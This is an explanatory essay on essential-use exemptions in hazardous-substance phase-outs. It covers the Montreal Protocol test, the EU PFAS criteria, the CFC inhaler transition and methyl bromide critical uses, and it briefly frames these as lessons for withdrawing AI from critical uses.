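# Essential-use exemptions: why phased-out hazards persist where substitutes fall short, and what this implies for withdrawing AI from critical uses

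## What an essential-use exemption is and how one is granted

An essential-use exemption is permission to keep making or using a hazardous product after its general phase-out, for a purpose that authorities consider necessary and without a feasible substitute. Governments have allowed such uses in their rules on ozone-depleting gases, pesticides, mercury and leaded fuel. Exemptions differ in how much of the old use remains and how long it lasts. Some exempted uses have ended, while others continue decades later with no end date in sight. The usual explanation is that a use persists because nothing adequate can replace it. That may be right, but a use could also persist because substitutes are merely expensive, because manufacturers lobbied well, or because the rules required too little of applicants.

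Essential-use exemptions are relevant to artificial intelligence because lawmakers who restrict AI already exempt some uses, and would probably exempt more under stricter rules. A society worried that people were gradually losing control of their institutions, for example, might try to withdraw AI from some activities while keeping it in those it considered critical. Past phase-outs of hazardous products would be one of the few guides to what would happen next.

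### The test in Decision IV/25

Most later exemptions follow a model adopted in 1992, when the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (the states and regional bodies bound by the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances) met in Copenhagen. They agreed that industrialised countries would stop producing halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, by 1 January 1994, and CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996. Developing countries had longer to phase out all of these substances. At the same meeting, the Parties adopted Decision IV/25, which sets the conditions for allowing new production after those dates.

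The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, explains the decision in UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005), a guide for governments that want an exemption. A use must meet two conditions. It must be "necessary for health, safety or ... critical for the functioning of society", which the Parties added includes cultural and intellectual aspects. There must also be no "technically and economically feasible alternatives" that are acceptable for health and the environment.

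Because of the word "economically", a substitute that performs perfectly well but costs too much does not count as a substitute, and the decision contains no figure for how much is too much. A use can therefore qualify as having no alternative when it only lacks a cheap one. The legal test does not distinguish between these cases, so anyone who wants to know whether exemptions persist for lack of substitutes or because of cost has to examine the two separately.

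Even when a use passes the test, new production is allowed only if the user has taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks, whether banked or recycled, are too small or too poor in quality to meet the need. The condition on stocks follows from the Protocol's scope. The Protocol limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, but it does not limit use. A company may therefore keep using CFCs that were made before the cut-off date or recovered from old equipment without an exemption. An exemption is a licence to make or import more, so a country with adequate stocks has no claim to one. The Parties applied this condition from the start, authorising no halon production for 1994 on the grounds that most applications had alternatives and that banked and recycled halon would suffice.

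### From application to authorised tonnage

A company or other organisation first applies to its own government, usually in the autumn, because it cannot request an exemption from the treaty's secretariat directly. If the government decides the case is worth taking up, it sends the secretariat a nomination, the formal request for an exemption, by 31 January.

According to UNEP, a government's nomination must describe the use, state the quantity wanted for each year, and explain why health, safety or society depends on the use. It must list the alternatives the applicant investigated and the reasons for rejecting them, and describe the emission controls and the attempts to buy stockpiled or recycled material at home and abroad. It must also disclose whether any regulation requires the applicant to use the substance, and describe any efforts to change that regulation. The Panel does not evaluate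 nominations that don't specify a quantity.

The secretariat forwards the file to the Panel, which gives it to one of its specialist committees, such as those for medical uses or halons. Committee members question experts named by the nominating government and sometimes visit the factory. By 30 April the Panel either recommends the nomination or reports that it cannot. A working group of the Parties discusses the result in June or July. The Parties decide at their annual meeting in the autumn and may attach conditions.

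The Parties grant a fixed quantity of a named substance for a stated period, normally a calendar year. The government then authorises the applicant, who must still find a willing supplier because the treaty permits production but does not require it. The Parties review the quantity every year and, every second year, whether the use is still essential. In an emergency between meetings, the secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes after consulting the Panel.

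By 2005 the Panel had recommended exemptions for only a few uses: inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease, some cleaning and bonding steps in making the Space Shuttle's rocket motors, laboratory and analytical work, and firefighting with one type of halon in Russia. It had declined to recommend CFCs for servicing refrigeration equipment or for certain other medical sprays. Laboratory work received a standing "global" exemption, so governments did not have to nominate it each year. The Parties later narrowed this exemption, and from 2002 it no longer covered tests for oil and grease in water, tests for tar in road-paving materials, or forensic fingerprinting.

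Such a short list suggests that the test was somewhat strict. It is hard to say how strict, because much of the selection happened before the Panel saw any applications. Cousins, De Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Finding essentiality feasible*, note that no Party ever applied for an exemption for luxury, convenience, leisure or decorative products. Governments seem either to have dropped the weakest cases themselves or never to have received them.

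### Five legal forms and who carries the burden of proof

An exemption written as an annual tonnage is demanding. Other treaties and laws allow uses to continue on quite different terms.

| Legal form | Example | When it ends | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual quantity | CFCs for inhalers, under the Montreal Protocol | At the end of the stated period, unless the Parties grant more | The applicant and its government must show need, lack of alternatives and lack of stocks |
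| Five-year specific exemption | Chemicals listed under the Stockholm Convention | Automatically after five years, unless extended | A Party registers without giving reasons, and must justify only an extension |
| Acceptable purpose | DDT against disease-carrying insects, under the Stockholm Convention | No expiry date | A Party registers without giving reasons |
| Professional's judgement | Mercury fillings for children and pregnant women | No date for the exception itself | A dentist must conclude that the patient needs one |
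| Omission from the ban | Leaded aviation fuel in the United States | Only when authorities extend the ban | Users need show nothing, and advocates of a wider ban must make the case |

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in living things. When its Parties list a chemical, they decide collectively which uses to exempt. Cousins and colleagues point out that the Convention, unlike the Montreal Protocol, has no criteria for that decision, only a list of information to consider, such as the available alternatives and the effects on society. Any proof that an exemption is needed comes at this stage. Afterwards, a country only has to register for the exemption, which for DDT means adding its name to a public DDT Register.

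The form of an exemption affects who bears the burden of proof. A maker of CFC inhalers had to justify its supply repeatedly to a sceptical committee, whereas a pilot who buys leaded fuel has never had to justify buying it. The form also determines what happens when nobody acts. An annual quantity expires unless someone renews it, while a use left out of a ban can continue indefinitely. Two uses with equally poor substitutes could therefore last for very different lengths of time.

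### The dispute over whether essentiality can be defined

For a long time the essential-use test belonged mainly to ozone policy. In 2019 Ian Cousins, an environmental scientist at Stockholm University, and several colleagues proposed it for PFAS. These are per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that people call "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. The proposal was to phase out the whole family and to sort its uses into three categories, which Cousins and colleagues restated two years later with examples:

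- **Non-essential** uses are nice to have. Fluorinated wax makes skis glide faster, and neither health nor society depends on that.
- **Substitutable** uses serve a necessary function that something else can also serve. Commercial airports need foam to put out fuel fires, and fluorine-free foams now do the job.
- **Essential** uses serve a necessary function and have no alternative yet. Surgical gowns have to repel many kinds of liquid, keep out bacteria and viruses, and stay breathable through a long operation.

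Even an essential use would have a time limit of a few years, followed by another review of the alternatives. The prospect of a phase-out is expected to encourage companies to develop those alternatives.

The categories apply to uses, never to chemicals or whole products. A mobile phone contains PFAS in its battery, screen coating, circuit boards and wiring, and the assessor must judge each of these uses separately, considering function at three levels. In a non-stick pan, for example, PFAS repel water and oil, which keeps food from sticking, which helps someone cook dinner. A use is essential only if it is needed at all three levels, so PFAS in pans are not essential, because people can cook in cast iron. This approach is sensible, but it requires a great many assessments, which is a drawback for a concept promoted mainly for its speed.

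Industry groups' main objection is that essentiality ignores actual risk. Risk depends on exposure as well as hazard, so an essential use that pollutes a river may do more harm than a trivial use that releases nothing. The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union made a similar argument in a 2020 position paper, whose title limits the criteria to cases where "unacceptable risk is demonstrated". EU law already accommodates this view. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a company can in some cases keep using a listed substance just by showing that it adequately controls the risk, however trivial the use.

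Cousins and colleagues reply that the objection gets the order wrong. If a chemical poses a demonstrated and unacceptable risk, regulators should already be removing it and don't need an essentiality test. The concept is meant instead for large classes of substances that share a worrying property, such as persistence, and most of which nobody has studied in detail. Assessing them one by one would take far too long, so Cousins and colleagues think it is better to presume against the whole class and let users argue for exceptions.

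This answers the practical problem convincingly but the objection about risk only partly, since a well-contained trivial use will still disappear along with the leaky ones. How much that matters depends on the hazard. If a chemical stays in groundwater more or less permanently, a late restriction cannot undo the damage, and losing some harmless ski wax seems minor by comparison. The industry's argument is stronger when the hazard fades once exposure stops, because waiting for a proper risk assessment then does less harm.

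Another complaint is that "essential" means whatever the person deciding wants it to mean. One industry representative pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments drew up quite different lists of essential activities. Critics added that a pre-pandemic ruling against PFAS in protective equipment would have left people exposed to the virus. Cousins and colleagues grant that answers will vary between places and over time. They think the law can handle this because EU pesticide rules already divide the Union into three zones with different growing conditions, and chemicals laws often contain emergency clauses. However, they don't really define what makes a use "critical for the functioning of society". They give a few examples, such as food, water, shelter and security, and leave each jurisdiction to decide the rest, perhaps with the help of surveys.

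The other half of the test, whether an alternative exists, is also less solid than it looks. A US military specification, which aviation regulators extended to civilian airports, in effect kept out fluorine-free firefighting foams. These foams reportedly came to match many of the fluorinated products at putting out fuel fires, but still could not win approval until Congress passed legislation that ended the requirement. The airports had an alternative in practice, but the rules did not recognise it. The Montreal question about compulsory regulations is meant to reveal such cases.

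### The European Union's criteria and their position in 2026

The most thorough attempt to define the terms is the European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024). The Commission observed that neither the Protocol nor any guidance had defined the Montreal criteria further. Under its own two criteria, which are close to the originals, a use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no acceptable alternatives. These criteria apply to the "most harmful substances", a list of hazard classes that includes carcinogens, hormone disruptors and chemicals that persist and accumulate.

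The definitions of "necessary" and "critical" are what is new. Necessary uses include treating illness, securing food and clean water, and keeping emergency services running. Critical uses include energy supply, transport, data processing, defence, scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage. Convenience, leisure, decoration and luxury normally do not qualify. Context also matters, so a substance may be essential in an operating-theatre lamp but not in a bedside lamp, or in an aircraft's engine but not in its carpet.

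The Commission is in one respect stricter about alternatives than the Montreal Parties. A substitute must be safer over its whole life cycle and perform well enough for society to accept, but it need not perform as well as the original. Assessors judge this for the market as a whole, not for an individual company. The headline criterion omits economic feasibility, but most of the relevant individual laws already require it. An assessor may begin with either criterion and stop as soon as a use fails one. Uses that pass both should normally receive a time limit and conditions that keep emissions as low as practicable.

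These definitions reduce disagreement about which uses are essential but don't end it. The list of critical functions covers most of a modern economy, and the Commission calls it non-exhaustive. Much therefore depends on how an assessor describes the use. The Commission advises describing it narrowly enough for applicants to show that there are no alternatives, but almost any use will have no alternatives if it is described narrowly enough.

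The criteria bind nobody until legislators write them into a particular law, and as of April 2024 no EU law defined essential use. A planned revision of REACH was the natural place to add a definition. On its website, the European Commission linked that revision to removing the most harmful substances from consumer products unless their use was "proven essential for society". On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected a first version the previous September, and opposition had been growing among member states, notably Germany, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Chemical industry federations welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed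 it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). The Commission can still amend the regulation's annexes, but the essential-use criteria have probably lost their main route into law and remain guidance for now.

The proposed restriction of PFAS, which covers around 14,000 chemicals, has gone ahead under the existing REACH rules, without essential-use criteria. The two European Chemicals Agency committees that assessed it disagree about exemptions, which EU law calls derogations (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, 2026). The committee on risk favours a full ban, while the committee on socio-economic analysis prefers a ban with derogations for specific uses. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). The risk committee wants any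 derogations to come with site-specific management plans, consumer labels and emissions reports (CMS, *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, 2026). Environmental groups want few derogations, all strictly time-limited. The Commission is expected to present its proposal in 2027. Under REACH, the case for each derogation can draw on jobs, trade and the cost to industry as well as on health and the availability of alternatives. Any exemptions for PFAS, the chemicals for which Cousins and colleagues revived the essential-use test, will therefore depend on a broader weighing of costs and benefits.

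## The exemption for CFC inhalers and how it ended

Inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease accounted for nearly all of the CFCs that the Parties exempted after 1996. World use in inhalers fell from about 10,000 tonnes a year to zero over roughly two decades as drug companies brought out inhalers with other propellants, and the exemption ended. The usual explanation, that a use lasts as long as it has no substitute, fits the overall decline better than its timing. A CFC-free version of albuterol, one of the most widely used asthma drugs, went on sale in the United States in 1996, yet CFC versions stayed on the market until the end of 2008.

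### Why a new propellant meant a new medicine

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that sprays a measured dose of a drug into the patient's mouth. The drug is mixed with a propellant, a gas kept liquid by pressure. Pressing the can releases a fixed volume of this liquid, which boils immediately and breaks up into droplets fine enough to reach the lungs. For decades the propellants were CFC-11 and CFC-12, and all of the propellant eventually went into the air.

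The propellant makes up most of the can's contents, so replacing it changes the medicine. The main replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), usually called hydrofluoroalkanes (HFAs) by drug companies, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. Additives that had kept a drug evenly mixed in CFCs often did not dissolve in HFCs, and the old valves and seals did not always work with the new propellant. Companies had to reformulate each drug and then show that the new version delivered the right dose and was safe to inhale for years.

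In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a full new drug application for each reformulated inhaler, according to a letter to the agency from the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America, a patient group (*Metered-dose inhalers (pMDIs) to Manage Chronic Respiratory Disease*, 2026). The switch therefore happened one drug at a time. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* dates the American launches of CFC-free albuterol to 1996, the steroid beclomethasone to 2000, ipratropium to 2004 and fluticasone to 2006. Switching was harder for firms without their own CFC-free technology. In 1997 some industrialised countries warned that they might convert late unless their independent manufacturers could license CFC-free designs, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of Decision IX/19.

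### From 10,000 tonnes to zero

In the late 1990s, manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to fill around 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). That is about 20 grams per inhaler. According to *Success for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an article on a fluorocarbon industry website, use peaked in 1997 and was about 300 tonnes in 2013. The figures for the years in between measure different things and don't form a single series.

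| Year | CFCs for inhalers (tonnes) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 10,000 | World use at its peak |
| 2002 | 6,060 | Requests by Australia, the European Community, Poland and the United States |
| 2003 | 3,270 | US allocation |
| 2006 | 1,002 | US allocation |
| 2007 | 167 | US allocation |
| 2010 | about 2,300 | Expected need, as estimated in 2009 |
| 2013 | about 300 | World use |
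| 2015 | 183 | Authorisation for China, the only one that year |

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Draft Decisions* (2000) lists the requests for 2002, of which the United States and the European Community made up 94%. The American allocations come from yearly notices by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), beginning here with *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* for 2003. Allocations fell steeply between the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006) and its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* for 2007, but use probably fell less, because companies could keep filling inhalers from stock.

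In 1997 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) thought that industrialised countries might need hardly any CFCs for inhalers by 2005, though it cautioned that nobody could predict the date exactly. The forecast was a few years too optimistic.

### How the Parties tightened the exemption

For the first few years, a company could still launch a new CFC inhaler and draw on the exempted supply. The Parties restricted this in December 2000 with Decision XII/2. Any CFC inhaler for asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) that an industrialised country approved after 31 December 2000 was non-essential unless the product itself met the two conditions of Decision IV/25. Brands already on sale were unaffected. Notes attached to the draft give two reasons: TEAP regarded new CFC inhalers as an obstacle to the transition, and the United States already had 18 brands of salbutamol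 (the international name for albuterol).

Decision XII/2 also created a way to remove drugs from the exemption one at a time. A government satisfied with the CFC-free inhalers on its market could notify the treaty's secretariat, which published the notice. Countries that made inhalers for export then had to leave the products covered by the notice out of their exemption requests, so an importing country could shrink an exporter's exemption. European governments filed their notices by active ingredient. Austria and Belgium, for instance, declared CFCs non-essential for eleven fast-acting drugs that open the airways, including salbutamol.

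Progress was still uneven, and in 2003 the Parties adopted a tougher rule. The preamble to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/5* cites TEAP's recent conclusion that developing, registering and launching CFC-free inhalers would not lead to full uptake "without appropriate domestic regulatory action". From their meeting in autumn 2005, the Parties would authorise no CFCs for an industrialised country that had not submitted a plan to end its use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers. Countries also had to specify the active ingredients and the intended market in their requests.

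A country without a salbutamol plan stood to lose its CFCs for every other inhaled drug as well. This penalty seems to have worked. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/5* records that the Parties at the 2005 meeting welcomed the progress industrialised countries had made in setting dates.

TEAP's finding counts against the idea that exemptions persist only because substitutes are lacking. By 2003 most industrialised countries had CFC-free salbutamol inhalers, but patients and doctors were still using the old ones, partly because of price. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that the new inhalers could cost up to three times as much and that some manufacturers were reluctant to commit to the switch while the cheaper ones remained available. The exemption helped keep the CFC inhalers on sale, and competition from them slowed the introduction of the replacements.

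### The American test for ending essential status

The United States had exempted inhalers long before the treaty. In 1978 the FDA banned CFC propellants in foods, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, except for five essential uses that included inhaled drugs to open the airways. The agency set criteria for adding uses to the list but no procedure for removing them, as it later acknowledged in *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations*. It added the last use in 1996, the year of the general phase-out.

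Writing a removal procedure took more than five years. The FDA's first outline, in 1997, drew almost 10,000 comments, and the final version appeared in the Federal Register (2002). An active ingredient kept its essential status until four conditions held:

- Companies sold a CFC-free product with the same ingredient, taken in the same way for the same illness, and about as convenient to use.
- Manufacturers could make enough of it to meet patients' needs.
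- Adequate data existed on how the product performed in everyday American use, outside clinical trials.
- Alternatives adequately served the patients who medically needed the old product.

If the FDA had approved CFC inhalers with the same active ingredient under two or more applications, at least two CFC-free products had to replace them. Convenience included how portable the inhaler was and how much strength and dexterity it required. The FDA also said it would consider whether some patients would be unable to afford the new product. In effect, it was asking for a near-copy of the old inhaler at an affordable price. Under the European Commission's 2024 criteria, by contrast, a substitute may perform somewhat worse than the original.

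The test also gave regulators more leeway in two ways. First, some commenters wanted the FDA to judge each product separately, or to keep a product on the list for as long as someone sold it. The agency refused because some companies would never find it worthwhile to reformulate, so the phase-out would never finish. Second, from January 2005 the FDA could remove an ingredient that nobody had reformulated if other treatments met patients' needs. Anyone who wanted to add a new use had to supply "compelling evidence" of substantial technical barriers and of an important health benefit that patients could not otherwise get.

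The FDA applied its full test to albuterol. The rule required two CFC-free products, the first of which arrived in 1996 and the second in 2001. The FDA then wanted evidence from everyday use and assurance that production could expand. In 2005 it decided to end the exemption on 31 December 2008, which also gave the United States the date it needed under Decision XV/5. Much of the twelve-year gap between the first substitute and the end of the exemption therefore resulted from how the FDA defined an adequate substitute. Some of that caution was surely justified for a drug that people use during an asthma attack.

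The FDA required less before ending the exemption for epinephrine inhalers, which Americans could buy without a prescription. It removed epinephrine from the list of essential uses even though no CFC-free version was on sale. The CFC inhalers left the market at the end of 2011, and the FDA did not approve a replacement with the same drug until 2018.

Manufacturers did not always want the exemption to last. In November 2005 GlaxoSmithKline asked FDA to remove three drugs from the essential-use list, according to the agency's docket for *Remove Metered-dose Inhalers (MDI) Containing the Single Active Moieties* (2005). One was fluticasone, and the company launched a CFC-free fluticasone inhaler in the United States the following year. A company with a new product has good reason to want the old one banned, so lobbying can shorten an exemption as well as prolong it.

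### The last users: developing countries, Russia and China

Developing countries could produce CFCs without an exemption until 2010. In 2008 the Parties extended the rule in Decision XV/5 to them. From the 2009 meeting, a developing country that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to submit at least a preliminary plan for ending the use of CFCs in salbutamol inhalers.

TEAP's *Final report on Decision XX/4* (2009) estimated that manufacturers would need about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs in 2010 and another 3,700 tonnes before the phase-out was complete. It was unclear where these would come from, because inhalers require pharmaceutical-grade CFCs and most other demand for the chemicals had disappeared. The Parties had considered a final "campaign", a coordinated production run to cover the remaining years, but TEAP could no longer say whether that made sense because it did not know which producers would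 still be operating. The other option was to buy stockpiles that their owners would otherwise destroy.

Demand then fell quickly. Russia, which the Protocol treats as an industrialised country, requested 212 tonnes for 2014. TEAP's medical committee recommended half of that, and Russia began looking for leftover stocks abroad, according to a meeting record from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. For 2015 the Parties authorised 182.61 tonnes for China and nothing for anyone else. In the same decision, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat as *Decision XXVI/2*, they asked governments to consider banning the launch or sale of new CFC inhalers, including any that regulators had already approved.

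The remaining use was due to end in 2016. By then, affordable CFC-free versions of every inhaled treatment were available worldwide, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, a bulletin from a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific. EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* states that American law still allows essential-use exemptions, although every former essential use has moved to ozone-safe alternatives.

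### What American patients paid

Generic albuterol inhalers in the United States contained CFCs, so when the ban removed them, patients had to buy brand-name inhalers. Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School and three colleagues measured the effect in a 2015 study, which RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* summarises. They examined private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma.

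The average out-of-pocket cost of an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 immediately after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. The Hospitalist's *Ban made inhalers 'expensive,' 'unaffordable'* puts the increase at 81%, slightly less than those averages imply. Use fell only slightly. Jena and colleagues estimated that a $10 rise in cost reduced use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. They detected no effect on hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits.

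This is fairly reassuring about people with private insurance, whose insurers absorbed part of the increase. Jena and colleagues did not study the uninsured, who had to pay all of it. The editors of JAMA Internal Medicine wrote in a note published with the study that the price rose from about $13 for a generic inhaler to more than $50 (quoted in OINDPnews, *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA*, 2015). An uninsured person who needed several inhalers a year may well have used fewer, but the study cannot show whether that happened or how it affected their health.

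### Whether the ozone layer gained enough

The same editors thought that the ban's ecological benefit was unclear and its benefit to drug companies undeniable. Critics had said much the same before the study came out, according to Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. The quantities involved support this view. World CFC production had passed a million tonnes a year in the 1980s, and inhalers at their peak used about 1% of that amount. At 20 grams each, 50,000 inhalers contain one tonne of CFCs. If each replacement cost $37 more, buyers and insurers paid roughly $1.9 million for every tonne kept out of the atmosphere. The estimate is crude, and much of the money was extra revenue for manufacturers rather than a real cost of making the inhalers, but the price was high by any measure.

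One reply is that the FDA had no authority to make this trade-off. Under the Clean Air Act, a medical product that releases CFCs can't stay on the market once it is no longer essential, however small its emissions. Another, more practical reply is that most of the remaining uses of CFCs were small, and the people defending each one could have claimed that it hardly mattered. Developing countries faced their own deadline in 2010 and would have had little reason to give up CFC inhalers if the United States had kept its own for the sake of cheap generics. The old inhalers also couldn't have stayed on the market indefinitely, since they depended on a few producers of pharmaceutical-grade CFCs that had lost their other customers.

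The critics seem right that the American ban, on its own, achieved little ozone protection for its cost. Their argument is weaker against the phase-out as a whole, which every country had to complete. Much of the extra cost came from patents and approval rules rather than from the new propellant. Waiting for cheap substitutes would have delayed the ban for a long time, because the FDA did not approve a generic CFC-free albuterol inhaler until 2020.

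### The replacement propellants

The gases that replaced CFCs in inhalers are about 95% HFC-134a and 5% HFC-227ea. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate 1,300 to 3,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to a hospital pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approves first lower-carbon pressurised metered dose inhalers for asthma* (2026). He said they made up 3% of the carbon footprint of Britain's National Health Service. A TEAP committee told a meeting recorded by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat that inhalers came to use about 10,000 tonnes of HFCs a year, about the same as their peak use of CFCs.

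This is a regrettable substitution, in which the replacement for one hazard later needs restricting too. The switch was still an improvement, because CFC-12 depletes ozone and is also a far stronger greenhouse gas than either HFC.

The Parties agreed to restrict HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It requires a phase-down rather than a phase-out, and each country can choose which uses to cut first. Inhalers therefore need no treaty exemption for now. In 2024 the Parties resolved to protect patients from shortages and sudden price rises and to return to the subject by 2027, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/6*. Meanwhile national rules differ, as TEAP sets out in its May 2026 progress report, *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026):

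- The **European Union** ended its exemption for inhalers in 2025 and brought them under its shrinking HFC quota. It will review the effect on healthcare in 2028.
- The **United Kingdom** still exempts inhalers. The government proposed keeping the exemption in a consultation that closed in December 2025, even as it proposed cutting other HFC uses faster than the EU.
- The **United States** gives inhaler manufacturers a yearly quota based on past consumption.

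The American quota does not appear to constrain inhaler manufacturers yet. For 2026, the EPA set aside extra HFC allowances in case they had unforeseen needs. Nobody applied by the April deadline, and the agency returned the allowances to the general pool, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

Supply may limit the use of HFC inhalers before the law does. A single British company makes almost all the pharmaceutical-grade HFC propellant for industrialised countries. It purifies ordinary HFC-134a, which comes from plants that typically cannot run below about 60% of capacity. As refrigeration and other large uses decline, those plants are merging or closing. TEAP expects pharmaceutical-grade HFCs to remain available into the early 2030s at rising prices, although one major supplier foresees limits in Europe from 2030. CFC inhalers had the same difficulty near the end,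 because a small exempted use depends on an industry that the phase-out is meant to shrink.

Dry powder inhalers need no propellant, and many patients already use them. But they don't suit some patients, including many young children, and replacing all pressurised inhalers with them would take years of investment. Companies are therefore reformulating pressurised inhalers again, with two new propellants. HFO-1234ze has almost no warming effect. HFC-152a causes much less warming than the current gases but is more flammable, so factories have to invest in fire protection.

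In May 2025, the United Kingdom's medicines regulator gave the first approval, to an HFO-1234ze version of Trixeo Aerosphere, AstraZeneca's inhaler for COPD. By July 2026, regulators in the EU, Australia and New Zealand had approved it too, according to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a set of slides presented to the Parties. On 21 July 2026, the British regulator approved the first inhalers with HFC-152a, two strengths of Chiesi's asthma steroid Clenil Modulite. Two other strengths will not be switched to the new propellant because they were due to be discontinued from October. Pharmacists had to find alternatives for the patients who used them.

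AstraZeneca has also applied in the United States, where it sells the same medicine as Breztri. In April 2026 the FDA extended Breztri's approval to asthma, but that decision did not concern the propellant (OINDPnews, *FDA approves AstraZeneca's Breztri Aerosphere budesonide / glycopyrrolate / formoterol MDI*, 2026).

How regulators classify the new versions may matter as much as how well they work. The European Medicines Agency handled the Trixeo switch as a change to an existing medicine, according to its *First reformulation of an inhaled medicine with environmentally friendly gas propellant*. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America wants the FDA to do the same. If the FDA requires full new applications again, each inhaler will receive a new product code. Insurers could then treat it as a new drug, and pharmacists could not substitute it automatically, so patients would need new prescriptions.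 Generic manufacturers are also nervous, and the FDA has urged them not to abandon inhalers they are developing, according to Citeline's *US FDA Urges Generics To Stay Engaged On Metered Dose Inhalers*.

The new propellants may have to be replaced too. HFC-152a is still an HFC, so it counts against the EU quota. HFO-1234ze does not, but it meets the definition of PFAS in the EU's proposed restriction, so European patients could come to depend on a derogation for it.

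## Methyl bromide and the difference a cap makes

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that kills insects, fungi, weeds and nematodes, tiny worms that attack plant roots. Farmers used it mainly to clear soil before planting high-value crops such as strawberries, tomatoes and cut flowers, according to the United Nations' *Phasing out Methyl Bromide in developing countries*. Fumigators also use it on grain, fruit and timber, and in warehouses and mills. Manufacturers made about 76,000 tonnes for agriculture in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Because the gas depletes ozone, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol brought it under the treaty in 1992 and eventually set phase-out dates of 2005 for industrialised countries and 2015 for developing ones.

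Some uses could continue after those dates. Governments could nominate farm and food-industry uses for a critical-use exemption, which came with an annual cap on tonnage like the one for CFC inhalers. Fumigating traded goods to stop pests from spreading, which the treaty calls quarantine and pre-shipment use, required no nomination and had no cap. Authorised critical uses in industrialised countries fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to 2.85 tonnes in 2025. Quarantine and pre-shipment use stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades and was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The cap may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of users differed in other ways too.

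### A test based on markets

Under Decision IV/25, an essential use has to matter for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas a critical use of methyl bromide only has to matter to a market. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, from 1997, requires a government to determine that losing methyl bromide for the use "would result in a significant market disruption". There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is available to the user, acceptable for health and the environment, and suited to the "crops and circumstances of the nomination".

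This wording allowed decorative uses that would probably have failed the older test. For 2005 the Parties authorised 250 tonnes for growing cut flowers under cover in Italy, and the United States requested 352 tonnes for turf grass.

Decision IX/6 also leaves it to the government making the request to judge market disruption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviews alternatives, emissions, stocks and research, but its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) notes that the decision does not make the panel responsible for judging disruption. The test is stricter than Decision IV/25 in one respect, because an industrialised country must show that it has research programmes to develop and deploy substitutes.

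The panel's methyl bromide committee set a numerical threshold for economic feasibility, which the essential-use test never had. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* (Wolverton, 2014) reports that in 2010 the committee advised that an alternative was not financially feasible if it cut a firm's gross margin by more than about 15 to 20%. Critics she cites had complained in 2008 that the committee focused on effects on industry and neglected the health and environmental costs of continued use.

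Farming margins are so thin that a modest loss of yield can exceed such a limit. For the 2006 season, the EPA estimated that California strawberry growers would lose 14% of their yield with the best available substitute, a mixture of two other fumigants. The agency also assumed a lower price, so it projected a somewhat larger fall in sales. Income per acre after operating costs would drop from $5,484 to $702.

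### What governments requested and received

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists the quantities for each year. All figures in the table are in tonnes.

| Year | Requested by the United States | Authorised for the United States | Requested by all industrialised countries | Authorised for all industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
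| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 4,044 | 3,867 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 1,460 | 1,261 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 484 | 484 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 270 | 270 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

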